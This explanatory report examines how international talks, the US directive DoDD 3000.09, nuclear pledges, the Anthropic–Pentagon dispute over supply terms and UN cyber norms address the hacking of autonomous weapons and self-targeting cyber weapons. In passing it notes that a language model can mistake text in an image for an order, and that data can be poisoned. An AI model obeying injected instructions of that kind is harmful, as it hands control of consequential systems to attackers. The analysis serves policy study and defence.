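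Turkey joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations. It said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. China's position is less clear. It supports developing rules within the CCW and asked in September for a mandate that everyone could accept. But in a 2022 working paper it proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined so narrowly that the ban would cover few weapons anyone is likely to build. One condition of the definition was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started.

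Opponents of a treaty are partly right that existing law already covers hacking. An army that knowingly uses munitions that a common spoofer can redirect towards a village risks breaking the ban on indiscriminate attacks. But existing law does not specify how much protection is enough, and the treaty's supporters have not filled that gap. The ICRC's proposed additions contain nothing on cybersecurity, so a treaty based on them would also cover it only by implication.

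Many supporters favour a two-tier treaty. SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, describes a first tier that would ban weapons that cannot comply with IHL and a second that would limit all others. A security rule could also have two tiers, banning weapons whose owners could not prevent foreseeable interference from sending them towards civilians and requiring tested safeguards for the rest.

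### What the American directive says about intruders

The US Department of Defense has a more explicit rule in DoDD 3000.09, its directive on autonomy in weapons. The current version, from January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update to the directive.

The directive also requires designers to build in safety features, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the possible consequences if the weapon struck the wrong target or unauthorised parties interfered with it. A long-range munition with a large warhead therefore needs stronger protection than a small one. This resembles Scharre's idea of damage potential, although the directive does not address how many weapons share the same flaw.

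Testers must check that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes realistic countermeasures. A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not choose new targets if it loses communications. These rules apply to the battery even though a person approves each strike.

The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and before deployment. It exempts some, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the approvals when there is an urgent military need. A waiver is more likely in wartime, when an enemy is also more likely to be attacking the weapon.

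Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, and concludes that any assessment reserved to the operator is a human one. An intruder who takes control of the system also fits this definition. The directive counts such an intruder as a threat because of its clause on unauthorised parties, and the Geneva text of December 2025 has no equivalent clause.

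A directive binds only the department that issues it, and the department can change it. Its requirements also have to be passed on to contractors. Some of the contracts that GAO examined left out cybersecurity at first, although the rule on interference had existed since the directive's first edition in 2012. UNODA's page for the March 2026 talks lists a SIPRI event on how states could use procurement to carry out their legal obligations and policy commitments. Contract requirements may improve cybersecurity more than another provision in a diplomatic text would.

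### Declarations, summits and nuclear weapons

The United States has also promoted the non-binding *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which more than 50 states have endorsed, though not Russia or China. The declaration calls for legal reviews, training against automation bias, and methods and documentation that a state's own defence staff can audit. Under it, states should also test the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI throughout its life, and be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

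"Security" is the only word in the list that clearly covers hacking, but it applies to all military AI, including the decision-support software that the Geneva talks do not cover. The ability to deactivate a system is less useful against an intruder who stays hidden, because no one will deactivate the system until it shows unintended behaviour.

Governments have also met at three summits on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. The last summit produced *Pathways to Action*. Fewer than half of the governments present endorsed it, and neither the United States nor China did. Heise's *Artificial Intelligence* describes recommendations to document how people make decisions when using automated weapons and to assess risks before deployment. At the A Coruña summit, a representative of Spain's National Cryptologic Centre warned about poisoned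 data.

The organisers also considered databases of the risks and side effects of military AI systems. Allies who shared a database could avoid repeating each other's mistakes. But an enemy who broke into it would find many of the allies' weaknesses in one place, so it would need better protection than most of the systems it described.

The firmest promises concern nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use them.

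The American, British and French wording covers more than the statement with China because it includes the information that leaders receive. Taken literally, the statement with China would permit software to handle everything up to the final choice. A president could keep complete control over the decision and still launch in response to a false warning. In 1979 and 1980, American officers avoided a mistake because they checked the sensors themselves. The 2022 promise protects this kind of human involvement in "informing" a decision. None of these promises is legally binding, and none rules out hacking another country's nuclear command system.

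The first version of the Political Declaration, issued in February 2023, repeated the broader nuclear commitment, but the final version, issued that November, dropped it.

### When a supplier sets the limit

In early 2026 Anthropic tried to set its own limits on how the Pentagon could use its Claude models. Its supply terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of people in the United States. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to permit any lawful use.

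Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's reasons in a statement of 26 February. He accepted that partially autonomous weapons were vital to democracies and that fully autonomous weapons might also prove necessary, but said current models were not reliable enough for the fully autonomous kind. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either prohibited use, but that the law and elected leaders, not a contractor, should decide what the armed forces may do.

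The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some agencies up to six months to phase them out. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures before her and found that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it considered the case. In May, American troops in Morocco were still using Claude through Maven.

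Both rulings were provisional, and they concerned the government's powers over a supplier. Neither court decided how much autonomy a weapon may have.

Each side had a reasonable concern. A military that depends on a model cannot easily plan a campaign around terms the supplier might reinterpret halfway through. But the supplier may know better than the buyer how the model fails, and a language model that can mistake text in an image for an order is a poor choice to control a weapon by itself. The Pentagon's directive might still allow this, because it permits fully autonomous weapons that pass its reviews.

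OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. Its published terms bar the use of its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon could therefore loosen the limit by changing its own policy. Anthropic's limit would have stayed in place until the company agreed to change it, but it would have covered only Anthropic's models. A government can turn to other suppliers, as Google's withdrawal from Maven had already shown.

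### Code that chooses its own targets

A cyber weapon can also select targets without human input. Stuxnet selected which controllers to attack inside a plant with no internet connection, where nobody could approve or stop each step. Its makers had chosen the plant in advance, so under the American test for missiles it resembles a semi-autonomous weapon sent after a specific group of targets. NotPetya attacked almost any vulnerable computer it could reach, which is closer to a missile that searches an area for anything matching a target description.

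The American directive covers neither kind, because it explicitly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. An officer who wants to send an autonomous drone against a radar may need approval from three senior officials, but the directive doesn't require that approval for autonomous code that would switch off the same radar. Other rules govern American cyber operations, and code that disables a radar usually does less harm than a warhead, but the exclusion is harder to defend for code that could open a dam or take over an armed drone.

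It is unclear whether the Geneva definition covers such code. Delegates wrote it with drones and missiles in mind, but the definition depends on what a system can do, so malware that could kill people by shutting down a hospital's equipment might qualify. On 3 September, a delegate from Nottingham University objected that the draft described engaging a target "with force", a condition that IHL does not impose. That phrase would let a government argue that software uses no force.

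IHL applies more broadly. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by legal experts at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, treats a cyber operation as an attack if those conducting it can reasonably expect it to injure people or damage objects. The rules on distinction and proportionality then apply, whether or not a person picks each target. The experts disagreed about whether an operation that stops a device from working without breaking it counts as an attack. The operation against Viasat's modems is one of these disputed cases, because the owners could in principle restore the modems by reloading the software.

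The duty to review new weapons also covers cyber weapons used for attacks. Unlike a munition, whose range is limited by its fuel, self-spreading code has no limit on how far it can go unless its developers write one, as NotPetya showed. Reviewers should therefore ask how the code recognises its target, what stops it from spreading, and when it deletes itself.

### The separate talks on cyberspace

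Diplomats discuss state hacking in another UN process. Its framework includes 11 voluntary, non-binding norms of responsible behaviour, according to Digital Watch's record of a July 2025 meeting. Under these norms, states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure in ways that break their own legal obligations. Among other things, they should also protect supply chains and report software vulnerabilities responsibly.

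A UN working group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report* describes the permanent Global Mechanism that the group created. The mechanism reports to the First Committee, which also voted on autonomous weapons in October. Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* records that the mechanism elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as its first chair and planned two groups, one on threats, norms and international law and one on helping countries build their defences.

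According to ICT4Peace (2026), states in the cyber process agree that international law applies in cyberspace but have put off the harder question of how it applies. The Geneva group has gone further on substance, with a working definition and a list of measures. But the cyber process is permanent, while the Geneva group needs a new mandate every few years. Both rely on consensus, and neither has produced a treaty.

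Neither the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons nor the cyber norms fully cover the hacking of an autonomous weapon. The Geneva talks deal with what the weapon's owner must do, and their texts since 2019 have largely left out the hacker. The cyber norms cover hackers, but mainly in peacetime and mainly to protect civilian systems. In war, an enemy's munition is a lawful target for a cyber operation, just as it is for a missile. The attacker still has to consider where the munition will go afterwards, because protecting a launcher by spoofing the munition so that it hits a village may break the same rules on civilian harm that bind the crew that fired it.

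If states followed them, the norms on supply chains and vulnerabilities would help the most. A government that kept hidden functions out of commercial components would make everyone's weapons safer, including its rivals'. But an army that plans to disable enemy munitions has a reason to keep secret the flaws it is supposed to report under the norms.
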